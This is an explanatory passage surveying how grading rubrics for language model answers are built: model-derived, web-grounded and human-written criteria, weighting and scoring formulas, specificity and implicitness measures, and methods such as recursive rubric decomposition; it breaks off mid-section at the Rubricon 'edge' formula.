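# Where the criteria for judging language model answers come from: the model, outside sources or people

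## What a criterion is and where it can come from

Many requests to language models have no answer key. A program can test whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs, but a speech has no single correct draft to compare against. People still have to grade such open-ended answers, to compare models or to reward good answers during training. A common method is to list what a good answer should contain and check each answer against the list. The list may come from a model using only what it learned in training, a model given web pages or reference works, or a person who knows the subject.

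*EVALAGENT* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for help drafting an academic talk on coffee intake and research productivity. A grader could give the draft 7 out of 10, but that score is hard to act on because a dull talk based on sound evidence and a lively talk based on bad evidence might both get a 7.

In *Autorubric*, an open-source grading toolkit, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) argue for a separate verdict on each criterion. A grader who scores everything at once tends to let one conspicuous quality influence the other judgements, which psychologists call a halo effect. Separate verdicts reduce that risk, and they let a researcher measure agreement on each criterion and find the unreliable ones. A developer can also use them to see which faults to repair. In Rao and Callison-Burch's own test, run in early 2026 on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations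 with Gemini-3-Flash as the grader, the model matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time, but caught only 14% of the answers labelled too long, against 70% of those labelled too short. Its overall scores still ranked the conversations well (a rank correlation of 0.81), so anyone looking only at those would probably not have noticed that it missed most of the overlong answers.

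A written criterion can also reduce how much the grader needs to know. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) compare two medical criteria in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. To apply "include all relevant clinical facts", a grader must already know the facts. If the criterion instead requires guidance on the acetaminophen dosage for a user who weighs 50 kg, the grader has much less to work out. Whoever wrote the criterion had to know what matters instead, which is a large part of why the source of criteria is worth studying.

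Splitting a standard into separate criteria does not guarantee better grading. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, tested checklists on 100 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. GPT-5-mini wrote a checklist from each prompt alone, and GPT-5 scored both answers against it. The preferred answer scored higher in 75 pairs and lower in 10, with 15 ties. The checklists therefore carried information about quality, but the test did not compare them with a single overall score. Zhou and Tan also cite Furuhashi and colleagues (2025), who found that checklists do not help consistently. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that presenting a rubric as a list of sub-criteria slightly lowered agreement between model graders, from 0.577 to 0.556 on a summarisation dataset and from 0.375 to 0.358 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written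 criteria. This is some evidence against the idea that splitting up a standard is enough to make graders agree.

### Terms

The *prompt* is the user's request. A *criterion* is one written statement that an answer can satisfy or fail. A *rubric* is the set of criteria used to grade answers, sometimes with a weight for each. A *prompt-specific* rubric applies to a single prompt, while other rubrics apply to a whole dataset or kind of task. The *generator* is the language model that writes criteria. The *judge*, which some papers call a verifier, is the language model that decides whether an answer satisfies the criteria.

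*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), traces the word "rubric" to educational measurement. Teachers use the word loosely, even for a single overall mark, which the survey calls a holistic rubric. An analytic rubric has separate scores for several dimensions, such as coherence and relevance. In an atomic rubric every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition, and most prompt-specific rubrics take roughly this form.

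How a criterion should be worded depends partly on what the judge sees. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) show the judge only the answer and one criterion, not the prompt. Each criterion therefore has to make sense on its own. It needs a clear pass condition, and it should test one requirement without referring to other criteria. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) describes a judge that receives the task, the whole answer and all 16 to 77 of the task's criteria in a single request. This judge has more context, but there is some risk of halo effects, which separate calls are meant to reduce.

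### From verdicts to a score

The simplest scoring rule is the share of criteria passed:

score = number of criteria satisfied ÷ number of criteria in the rubric

Skalnes and colleagues use this rule deliberately, because they want to know whether two rubrics cover the same concepts, regardless of how important those concepts are in each. When grading answers, though, treating all criteria equally can go badly wrong. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Not All Criteria Matter*, using a question about the capital of France. One answer correctly names Paris. Another names the wrong city but gets a higher score because it has a heading and a friendly closing, and the rubric has criteria for both. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, because an answer that satisfies three criteria describing the same recommendation gets credit for it three times.

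Weights are the usual remedy. Where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, the weighted score is

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ ÷ Σ max(wᵢ, 0)

The score is the sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria divided by the sum of the positive weights. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so an answer satisfies it by committing that fault. The denominator leaves out negative weights so that the best possible answer, which satisfies every positive criterion and no negative ones, scores exactly 1.

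Suppose the rubric for the coffee talk has three criteria, with weights chosen for illustration:

- The response should be an academic talk (weight 5).
- The response should focus on big-picture questions (weight 3).
- The talk presents a correlation between coffee and published papers as proof that coffee causes productivity (weight −4).

A draft might be recognisably a talk but get lost in the details of one survey and claim that coffee makes researchers productive. It would earn the 5 points, miss the 3 and lose 4, for a score of (5 − 4) ÷ (5 + 3) = 1/8. Without the causal claim, it would have scored 5/8.

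A draft that fails both positive criteria and makes the causal claim scores −4/8. Papers differ on whether to keep such negative scores. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and cultural competence, keeps them on the grounds that a wrong answer that also contains fabrications misleads its reader. Rao and Callison-Burch clip scores to between 0 and 1. Clipping gives tidier numbers but gives the misleading draft the same 0 as a blank page.

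The phrasing of a criterion also affects the score. If the third criterion rewards avoiding the fault instead of penalizing it ("the talk does not present the correlation as proof", weight +4), the same draft scores 5/12 instead of 1/8. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of expert rubrics for law and finance, addresses this with a second score that adjusts for the lowest result a rubric allows. In the coffee example, rescaling so that the minimum of −4/8 counts as 0 and the maximum as 1 gives 5/12 under either phrasing. Raw weighted scores from rubrics with different amounts of negative weight are therefore not really comparable.

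The weights can come from people or from a model. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, had people assign them on a scale from −5 to +5, where weights of ±4 and ±5 mark requirements or faults that decide whether an answer is acceptable at all. Tkachenko and colleagues have the generator label each criterion critical, major or minor, with weights of 5, 3 and 1. Yang and colleagues doubt that a model can weigh a whole list at once, so they ask it which criterion in each pair matters more, presenting every pair in both orders and treating contradictory replies as a tie. They enter each preference in a matrix as a fixed ratio and take the weights from the matrix's principal eigenvector. If the comparisons are fully consistent, those weights reproduce every ratio exactly.

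Verdicts can also be finer than pass or fail. Sharma and colleagues tried giving half credit for a partly satisfied criterion. They measured agreement between judges and human graders with an F1 score averaged over the possible verdicts. It fell from 0.72–0.76 with two verdicts to 0.53–0.57 with three. Some of that drop is expected, since three labels leave more room to disagree than two.

### What the writer has in view

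The three criteria for the coffee talk stand for three sources, which differ in what the writer has in view while writing.

A criterion is *model-derived* if the generator that wrote it saw only the prompt. An example is "the response should be an academic talk". Anything the generator adds to the prompt's wording comes from its training.

Wadhwa and colleagues give "the response should focus on big picture questions" as an example of a criterion that a good talk should meet even though the prompt doesn't state it. Their system finds such criteria in published advice. A model turns the request into search queries, such as one about the key components of an academic talk, and condenses the results from university sites and academics' blogs into criteria. These criteria are *externally grounded*, meaning that a model writes them from documents supplied to it. The documents can contain facts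 as well as advice. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) describes a pipeline for Yuanbao Search in which a model uses the top 15 search results to turn a vague heading like "Performance" into "3.5× AI performance over the prior generation". The system then checks figures, names and time-sensitive claims against search evidence.

A researcher who has reviewed many such studies might write the criterion about correlation and cause. Such a criterion is *human-written*, and its writer draws on their own expertise. Sharma and colleagues had people write and review all 2,593 criteria for their 101 research prompts without model drafts, because someone who reviews a model's list may anchor on it. The experts who wrote the criteria had strong science and engineering backgrounds and kept to fields they were familiar with, but they were not specialists in the subject of each prompt.

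A model could easily have produced the criterion about cause, and a person could have written the other two, so the wording of a criterion does not reveal its origin, which is the basis for the division here. Researchers measure separately whether a criterion is specific and whether it is implicit, meaning that the prompt does not state it. Origin is still worth recording, partly because a judge's verdicts match people's less often with model-derived rubrics than with human-written ones.

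Model-derived and externally grounded criteria differ less than their names suggest, because a model writes both. In Wadhwa and colleagues' system, GPT-4o mini writes the queries, rates the pages, reads them and writes the criteria. The retrieved page may also have been in the model's training data, since a university's public guide to giving talks is the kind of text developers train on. The model might therefore have offered the same advice from memory. Retrieval changes what text the model has in its context when it writes the criteria, and it lets someone trace a criterion back to a source.

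When a criterion links to a web page, a reader can check how well the page supports it. Sometimes the support is clear. For a request to plan a gallery show, Wadhwa and colleagues trace a criterion about a detailed timeline to an art website that advises organisers to develop a timeline and budget. In another case, the support is much weaker. The request was for a short story about a man who waits beside the victim of a fatal car crash, and the criterion was that the narrative should juxtapose memories of life with the reality of death. The linked passage discusses David Foster Wallace's essay on luxury cruises and mentions an "interesting juxtaposition" of tall tale and anthropological distance. It doesn't mention death, so the model must have taken that from the prompt. The criterion may still be a good one, but the page gives it almost no authority. A model-derived criterion has no such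 source for a reader to check.

### Mixed cases

Many published methods are hard to assign to just one of the three sources. Zhou and Tan's toolkit reproduces seven pipelines that write a separate checklist for each prompt. The generator works from the prompt alone in only one of them. In the other six, it also receives a reference answer, sample answers of varying quality, or both.

Researchers usually give the model that generates criteria more than the prompt to keep the criteria from becoming vague. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, warn of "rubric drift", in which criteria written from the prompt alone turn out generic, invented, or unrelated to the answers that models actually give. They therefore also give the generator a reference answer and a set of written principles. After pooling criteria from several models, they show the generator two of the highest-scoring answers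 and have it write harder criteria based on what makes them exceptional. For example, a check on whether code is correct might become a check on whether it handles an edge case efficiently. In *QUBRIC* (2026), the generator compares a stronger answer from a teacher model with a weaker one from the model being trained, and turns their differences and similarities into criteria.

Criteria are still model-derived when the generator works from sample answers that models wrote without looking anything up. An expert's reference answer brings human knowledge into the rubric, even though a model words the criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues' generator always receives answers from a strong model, and it can also use expert answers or examples of expert rubrics when a task comes with them, so the origin of its criteria can differ between datasets. In the Yuanbao pipeline, three models first answer the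 query with live web search, and a further step extracts candidate criteria from their answers, so information from the web reaches the rubric through the sample answers.

Earlier human-written rubrics can serve as examples too. *RubricRAG* (2026) retrieves rubrics that people wrote for similar prompts and shows them to the generator before it writes a new one. On HealthBench, showing Qwen3-14B randomly chosen human rubrics made its own rubrics modestly more similar to the physicians' rubrics, and showing it rubrics from similar prompts helped further. The new rubric draws on the physicians' expertise, but they applied that expertise to other patients' questions, and how much of it carries over depends on the model.

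## Specific and implicit criteria, and how each is measured

People rarely state everything they want from an answer in their request. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, suggest that users either want to save time or aren't sure what they need. Wadhwa and colleagues add that some details seem too obvious to mention. In the case of the coffee talk, the user may never have given an academic talk and not know what a good one contains, or may have given so many that they see no point in spelling it out.

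Speakers usually expect listeners to use shared context to work out what was left unsaid. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this, using 205 scenarios that pair a simple request with unstated constraints, such as privacy or accessibility needs. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. Models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but they did so inconsistently, and model updates could make them less reliable. Putting every requirement into one prompt lowered performance because the models had trouble following long, complex instructions. Newer models may handle such prompts better, but a grader can still put unstated requirements in the rubric without lengthening the prompt.

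Some of these requirements can be inferred from the prompt. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,147 answer pairs with human-written rubrics, gives the example of explaining blockchain to grandparents. The prompt does not forbid jargon, but a good answer avoids it. Similarly, a walking tour for the elderly needs rest breaks and accessible routes.

Other gaps are harder because the missing information could be almost anything. Whether coffee is good for you depends partly on whether you have hypertension, which can't be inferred from the question. A rubric can still require the answer to ask about it or to cover the main cases. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who wants to know the savings from 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. A model-generated rubric checked the arithmetic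 instead, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3%.

Such prompts are common in the datasets used to compare models. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o label 3,580 prompts from five datasets, allowing more than one label per prompt. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information. Three models independently agreed that 1,881 of the prompts, just over half, needed more context.

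The team then gave evaluators invented context, written as follow-up questions and answers. Agreement among five model evaluators rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, even though the answers they compared had not changed. Agreement among people rose by 3 to 5 points, which was not statistically significant. The model evaluators also switched from preferring Gemini-1.5-Flash to preferring GPT-4o. Human evaluators switched only when the two models had also received the context and written new answers. Some of the disagreement, at least among model evaluators, therefore seems to come from different guesses about what the user wanted.

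### What counts as implicit

Definitions differ on whether obvious but unstated requirements count as implicit. Wadhwa and colleagues call a criterion implicit if the prompt does not state it, it is specific to that prompt, and a good answer should meet it. They class extremely obvious unstated requirements, such as staying on topic, as explicit. Sharma and colleagues use "implicit" for anything a well-informed person would expect without asking, such as side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. A doctor might find that requirement too obvious to count as implicit under Wadhwa and colleagues' narrower definition, while a patient might never have thought of it.

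*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) uses "implicit" for criteria that rely on a native speaker's knowledge. As with the acetaminophen dosage, the wording has to supply that knowledge, and model judges systematically diverged from human experts on these criteria. A criterion that is implicit in Wadhwa and colleagues' sense can still tell the judge exactly what to look for.

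### Measuring specificity

Specificity is how precisely a criterion says what to look for in an answer. Wadhwa and colleagues approximate it by word rarity, using a measure from Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Control the Specificity in Neural Response Generation*, whose aim was to stop chatbots from falling back on replies like "I don't know". Applied to criteria, the calculation starts with the inverse frequency of each word w:

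IWF(w) = log(1 + |R|) ÷ f_w

Here |R| is the number of criteria in the pool and f_w is the number of them that contain the word. A criterion's raw score is the highest value among its words, on the reasoning that a sentence is specific as long as some of its words are. The 2018 paper then rescales the raw scores to run from 0 to 1:

specificity(c) = (raw score of c − lowest raw score) ÷ (highest raw score − lowest raw score)

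Wadhwa and colleagues' printed formula omits the rescaling, although they call the measure normalized and their published scores look consistent with it.

The rescaling simplifies the measure because the logarithm is the same for every word and cancels out. In a large pool where at least one word occurs only once, the score is close to 1 ÷ f_w for the rarest word in the criterion. If that word appears in two criteria, the score is about 0.5, and if it appears in ten, about 0.1.

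Take two criteria for the coffee talk and an imaginary pool of 1,000 criteria, with word counts chosen for illustration:

- "The response should be an academic talk." The rarest word is "talk", which appears in 25 criteria. The raw score is log(1,001) ÷ 25 = 0.28, and the rescaled score is about 0.04.
- "The response should focus on big picture questions." The rarest word is "picture", which appears in 8 criteria. The raw score is log(1,001) ÷ 8 = 0.86, and the rescaled score is about 0.13.

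That ordering is reasonable, but the measure can easily mislead. "The talk should have pizzazz" would score 1 if no other criterion used the word "pizzazz", even though it gives a grader little idea what to look for. Changing "pizzazz" to "energy" would lower the score sharply while hardly changing the meaning.

The same thing happens with real criteria. One of Wadhwa and colleagues' prompts is a request for help with a podcast about sleep for people who rarely sleep. A web-derived criterion about the emotional effects of sleep deprivation on relationships, work and daily life scores 0.5 because of the word "deprivation". A model-derived criterion about including humor or light-heartedness "if appropriate" also scores 0.5, although it would suit almost any podcast. Another web-derived criterion, for practical takeaways after the personal stories, specifies what to include and where, but it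 scores 0.009 because its words are common.

A criterion can also be precise about something that doesn't matter. *RubricBench* shows a model-generated rubric for a request to convert database queries from one language to another. The rubric requires particular software libraries, which the user never mentioned. A library's name is the kind of rare word that raises a specificity score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues rated 574 human-written and 732 model-written criteria for strictness and necessity. The model-written criteria received the lowest necessity rating more often (17.9% against 10.1%), and their strictness correlated less with their necessity (0.13 against 0.31).

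*PReMISE* (2026) measures a rubric's specificity by testing whether it applies to the prompts it is meant for and whether it can tell them apart from other kinds of prompts. This is closer than a word count to what people usually mean by a specific rubric. A demand for pizzazz would probably do badly on this test, since it could apply to nearly any piece of writing.

### Measuring implicitness

Wadhwa and colleagues measure implicitness by how few of a criterion's words also occur in the prompt:

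implicitness(c) = 1 − |W(x) ∩ W(c)| ÷ |W(c)|

W(x) is the set of words in the prompt and W(c) is the set of words in the criterion, both without stopwords (common words like "the" and "should"). The original formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

The prompt for the coffee talk is "Help me draft an academic talk on coffee intake vs research productivity". With stopwords removed, the criterion "the response should be an academic talk" has three words: "response", "academic" and "talk". The prompt contains two of them, so the criterion's implicitness is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The criterion about big picture questions has five words: "response", "focus", "big", "picture" and "questions". The prompt contains none of them, so this criterion's implicitness is 1.

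This measure can give a high score to a criterion that only paraphrases the prompt. "The presentation should examine how caffeine consumption relates to scholarly output" adds almost nothing to the request, but it scores 1 because it shares no words with it. The measure can also give a low score to a criterion that adds something new. The prompt never includes the requirement that "the talk should not treat the link between coffee intake and research productivity as causal", and a novice might well overlook it. Because five of its eight remaining words come from the prompt, it scores only 0.38, barely above the criterion that the response should be a talk.

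Generic criteria also score high on implicitness. For the sleep podcast, a criterion asking for a summary of the key points gets a perfect 1, although a summary would suit a podcast on any subject. Word overlap can show that a criterion does not copy the prompt, but not whether a person would have thought of it.

### What human raters thought

Wadhwa and colleagues had three annotators, two freelancers and a linguistics graduate, rate some 700 criteria for 54 prompts. The annotators scored a criterion's *obviousness* as 1 if the prompt stated it or common sense implied it, and 0 otherwise. They scored its *utility*, or how much it matters when assessing an answer, from 1 to 3. A 3 meant that an answer would be noticeably worse if it failed the criterion, a 2 meant "nice-to-have", and a 1 meant little or no relevance.

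The April 2025 comparison covers four sources of criteria. In prompt decomposition, a model splits the prompt into its stated constraints. For the over-generated set, a model writes 30 criteria from the prompt, more than it would usually offer, and then ranks them. The web-derived criteria come from the team's own search system, and the human-written criteria come from the same datasets as the prompts.

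| Source of criteria | Average number per prompt | Specificity | Implicitness | Obviousness (0–1) | Utility (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt decomposition | 6 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 2.94 |
| Over-generated by a model | 30 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 2.67 |
| Web-derived | 22 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 2.46 |
| Human-written | 9 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 2.69 |

The specificity scores separate the sources of criteria less clearly than they appear to. The web-derived criteria score significantly higher than the over-generated ones, but their lead of 0.01 over prompt decomposition is not statistically significant. The human-written average is high largely because of one dataset, BiGGen Bench, where it reaches 0.48. Each criterion in that dataset describes a top-scoring answer, often at length, and a longer criterion is more likely to include a rare word. Without BiGGen Bench, the human-written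 average falls to 0.16, close to the web-derived 0.14.

The human-written criteria for *Art or Artifice*, a set of story prompts, are at the other extreme, averaging only 0.06. All 12 prompts share the same 14 tests of creativity. If the pool counts every repeat, each word in those tests appears at least 12 times, so no criterion could score much above 0.08. Here the low score does reflect a real lack of specificity, because the criteria are not tailored to any one prompt.

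Extra detail does not necessarily help a judge. Sharma and colleagues added short, concrete examples to their human-written criteria, and agreement between model and human graders rose by 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a model rewrote the criteria with more qualifiers and examples, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. The added words could easily have raised the criteria's specificity scores, even though the rewritten criteria were worse instructions.

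The "human-written" row includes some criteria that a model drafted. Of the 150 criteria in that row that the annotators rated, 63 came from datasets where a model wrote the first draft and, in most cases, people checked it afterwards.

Human annotators rated the web-derived criteria as the least obvious and least useful, and the criteria from prompt decomposition as the most obvious and most useful. Some of this is almost inevitable, since decomposed criteria restate what the user asked for, and annotators were unlikely to call that unimportant.

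A criterion with a high utility rating won't necessarily help to separate two answers. For a prompt requesting the opening of a story about time travel, one model-derived criterion was that the response should fit that theme. All three annotators called it obvious and gave it the maximum utility rating of 3, but nearly any competent answer would meet it. For a caption to a dance video, one criterion was that the response should include relevant emojis. Only one annotator called this obvious, and its utility rating averaged 2, but it might well distinguish one caption from another even though it is minor.

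The annotators may also have undervalued criteria outside their own expertise. The prompts ranged from short stories to legal frameworks and financial reports, and someone who would never have thought of a requirement may not see why it matters. The annotators agreed little on the less obvious criteria. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was about 0.25 for both the obviousness and the utility of web-derived criteria, compared with 0.88 and 0.64 for criteria from prompt decomposition.

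Still, missing expertise probably doesn't fully explain the low ratings. In Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, the people who wrote the criteria also set their importance, and most failures on implicit criteria involved ones they had marked optional. This fits the annotators' view that many unstated requirements are nice to have. Implicit criteria and those about synthesizing information together made up 45–50% of all failures by three commercial research agents. That share overstates how much harder implicit criteria are to meet, because they are one of the two largest groups in the benchmark.

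Less obvious criteria are not necessarily less useful. The human-written set was slightly less obvious than the over-generated one (0.73 against 0.78) and received almost the same utility rating (2.69 against 2.67). The overall pattern is at most suggestive, since it rests on only four averages. Still, it is a reason to combine sources, because a rubric made up only of non-obvious criteria could miss what the user asked for.

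### General and prompt-specific rubrics

Whether specificity helps a judge is a question that word counts and utility ratings leave open. *RubricRAG* includes a direct test on medical prompts from HealthBench. Models from the Qwen family had to prefer a good answer over a bad one under four conditions:

- no rubric, with the judge giving each answer a single overall score;
- five general axes, such as accuracy, completeness and communication quality;
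- 37 narrower criteria that many prompts share;
- criteria that physicians wrote for the particular prompt.

With a rubric, the judge checked each criterion separately for each answer, and the answer with more points won. Prompt-specific criteria consistently gave the highest accuracy, and the 37 shared criteria also did better than no rubric. The more general criteria produced many ties because judges often marked both answers as satisfactory.

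For example, in one HealthBench prompt, a woman in labor at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. An answer that correctly describes the McRoberts maneuver, a way of repositioning the mother's legs when the baby's shoulders are stuck, may pass a general criterion for accuracy, and so may one that tells her to arrange an urgent transfer. But the physicians' rubric gives 10 points for explaining that staff will arrange a transfer if complications arise, and takes away 10 for recommending maneuvers that a person in labor could never perform on herself.

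Adding further general criteria may not break such ties. If both answers are reasonably accurate, complete and clear, they will probably also both meet a criterion for helpfulness. Only a criterion on which the two answers differ can break the tie, and the details of a particular request are a good place to find such differences.

The way *RubricRAG* produced the bad answers probably makes the advantage of prompt-specific criteria look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The good answers came from physicians. For the bad ones, a Qwen3 model received the prompt along with rubrics for randomly chosen other prompts, and had to write an answer that followed those rubrics. Such an answer can easily be polished and broadly sensible but miss what this user needs, a fault that prompt-specific criteria catch and general ones let through. Two answers that both address the right question would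 be harder to tell apart. The physicians' answers were also far from perfect, averaging only about 0.37 out of 1 when a model judge scored them with the prompt-specific rubrics.

Prompt-specific criteria can also produce ties. *RubricBench* includes a request for hydration advice for which both answers satisfied every item of the human-written rubric. The judge still had to choose, so it picked the answer it considered closer to healthy hydration practices, a standard that was not in the rubric.

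## Criteria drawn from the model's own knowledge

The simplest way to write criteria is to go through the prompt and turn each requirement into a yes-or-no question. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this for 500 prompts. One prompt asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, from ten customers, followed by a two-sentence summary. Each review must start with the customer's number. This prompt yields eight questions. One asks whether each review is just one sentence long, and the answer is no if even one review is longer.

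The team scores a model by pooling the questions from all prompts:

score = requirements met across all prompts ÷ requirements in all prompts

Pooling gives more weight to prompts with many requirements. If a model meets all 3 requirements of one prompt and 4 of the 8 in another, its pooled score is 7/11, or 0.64. Averaging its scores on the two prompts would give 0.75. Three language-processing experts graded answers from models such as GPT-4 and Claude-v1 this way. They agreed with each other more than when they gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, particularly on the harder prompts.

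Experts wrote the 2,250 questions, so these count as human-written criteria. But nearly everything in them comes from the prompt, and a model can extract that too. In *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual test of instruction following, GPT-4o extracted the requirements. Two annotators checked a sample of 60 prompts, partly to make sure that each requirement was explicit in the prompt.

A list that restates the prompt also keeps the prompt's gaps. Another *InFoBench* prompt requests a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one resulting question is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues point out that people disagree about what "helpful" means. A generator that uses its own knowledge of hotels could instead write a question about whether the questionnaire covers cleanliness, noise and staff.

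Later methods leave more of the criteria to the model. *WildBench* (2024), a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, uses a model-generated checklist of 5 to 10 questions for each prompt. Cook and colleagues' TICK (2024) and Wei and colleagues' RocketEval (2025) also turn a prompt's requirements into a checklist.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested TICK and RocketEval on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the criteria, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each answer met them. A rubric was right about a pair if the better answer met more of its criteria, and ties earned half credit. TICK's checklists were right 71.0% of the time and RocketEval's 73.0%, only slightly more than the 70.1% for rubrics written from a plain request.

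### Writing more criteria than needed

A model's first few criteria tend to be the ones anybody would think of. An easy way to get past them is over-generation, which Wadhwa and colleagues used to produce the ranked 30-item lists in their comparison. Based on their annotators' ratings of obviousness, such a list contains six or seven non-obvious criteria, while a six-item list made by splitting the prompt usually contains none.

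If the model, like the annotators, rates obvious criteria as the most useful, a grader who keeps only the ten highest-ranked may throw away the less obvious ones that the longer list was meant to produce.

Another option is to sample several complete drafts. Suppose that a model mentions a certain requirement in one draft out of ten, and that the drafts are independent. The chance that at least one of k drafts includes the requirement is

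1 − 0.9ᵏ

which is 41% for five drafts and 96% for thirty. If the model never mentions the requirement, the chance is zero for any number of drafts.

Drafts from different models can fill some of those gaps. Li and colleagues call it "perspective bias" when one model's blind spots and preferences shape a whole rubric. To counter this, they pool drafts from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and have a model merge duplicates and resolve conflicts. Their dataset, RubricHub, covers about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. The medical and writing prompts average more than 30 criteria each.

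To test the steps of their pipeline, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on rubrics from each stage and scored the model on HealthBench. It reached 60.9 with rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote directly, 63.8 once the generator also had a reference answer and written principles, 65.0 with pooling, and 66.2 with the harder criteria added at the end. Pooling added 1.2 of the total 5.3 points, a fairly small gain, though the generator already had a reference answer by that stage.

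### Splitting criteria that too many answers pass

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, treat a criterion as too broad when more than a few sample answers pass it. Their method, recursive rubric decomposition, works as follows:

1. The generator, GPT-4o in the main experiment, receives the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It proposes about seven criteria.
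2. A judge checks each criterion against the eight answers. If more than two of them pass, the generator writes two narrower criteria.
3. Filters remove criteria that overlap with or contradict others, and criteria that favour answers from a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over answers from GPT-4o.
4. The loop stops after the filters have rejected 15 proposals. By the third round a rubric has about 20 criteria.

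One example is a legal question about a man who sues his former roommate for malicious prosecution. A criterion in the first draft requires the answer to consider "the legal elements required to prove malicious prosecution". The final rubric lists these elements: someone began criminal proceedings, the proceedings ended in the accused's favour, there was no probable cause, and there was malice. No outside document was involved, although the sample answers may have supplied some of the law.

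Shen and colleagues tested the method on 350 answer pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair and also judged them. The team ran the same comparison on PPE, a set of about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers.

| What the judge used | JudgeBench accuracy | PPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
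| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Rubric written in one pass with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Recursive decomposition, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

The rubrics from the prompt alone made the judge worse on both sets, whether the model was GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-405B. Ties may partly explain why the 42.9% score is below chance, since the judge prefers an answer only if it scores strictly higher, and broad criteria often give both answers the same score. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' test, where ties earned half credit, directly generated rubrics stayed above 50% on all nine sets, although that test also used a newer generator.

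The case for more criteria, and its limit, can be put in a formula. Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on how often a rubric picks the wrong answer. If all m criteria are equally good and have equal weight, it is

P(wrong) ≤ exp( −mμ² ÷ (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]) )

Here μ measures how strongly a criterion tends to favour the better answer, σ² is the variance of its errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two criteria. If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), each new criterion lowers the bound. If they are correlated, m criteria are worth only as much as

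m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 20 criteria are worth about 4.2 independent ones, and no number of criteria is worth more than 5. The formula also assumes that μ is positive. Criteria based on a false belief can favour the worse answer, and adding more of them does harm.

The adjusted weights in the last row of the table are meant to correct for this correlation. They need no human labels, only a record of which criteria tend to pass and fail together. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores, the weights are proportional to Σ^(−1/2) times a vector of ones. For example, if three criteria have equal variance, and two have a correlation of 0.9 while the third is unrelated to either, the related criteria each get a weight of 0.73 and the unrelated one gets 1. The pair counts for 1.45 instead of 2, so the method reduces double counting but doesn't remove it.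 The 2.5-point gain over equal weights on PPE is better evidence than the 3.3-point gain on JudgeBench, because PPE has a much larger sample and the JudgeBench gain amounts to only about 12 pairs.

Repeatedly splitting criteria can also move a rubric away from what the user wanted. One PPE prompt asks for a sales email about website speed, as short as possible and focused on the money the customer would make. The first draft of the rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on unnecessary technical detail. The final version has 30, including criteria for case studies, a metaphor, statistics, an outline of the process and a mention of technologies such as caching. The word limit is gone, leaving only a vague criterion about concise language. An email that met all 30 criteria would be long and technical.

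The same thing happened on a small scale with a trick question that asks how many apples are left if there are 10 today and 1 was eaten yesterday. The first rubric required the answer 10 and an explanation. The generator then ran out of useful distinctions and added two criteria that reward imaginative storytelling about the apples. Shen and colleagues discuss this risk and rely on the overlap filter and the stopping rule to contain it, but those safeguards were not enough in these two examples.

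### Looking for faults the rubric misses

Comparing good answers shows where they differ, but a rubric can also miss a fault that none of the sample answers has. Tkachenko et al. and Yang, Zhang et al. both have a model write new answers to expose such faults.

In Rubricon, Tkachenko and colleagues' method, the generator receives the prompt and five answers from a strong model, and writes five draft rubrics. A judge then applies every criterion to these answers and to three from a weak model. The difference in pass rates is the criterion's edge:

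edge = pass rate among strong answers − pass rate among weak answers

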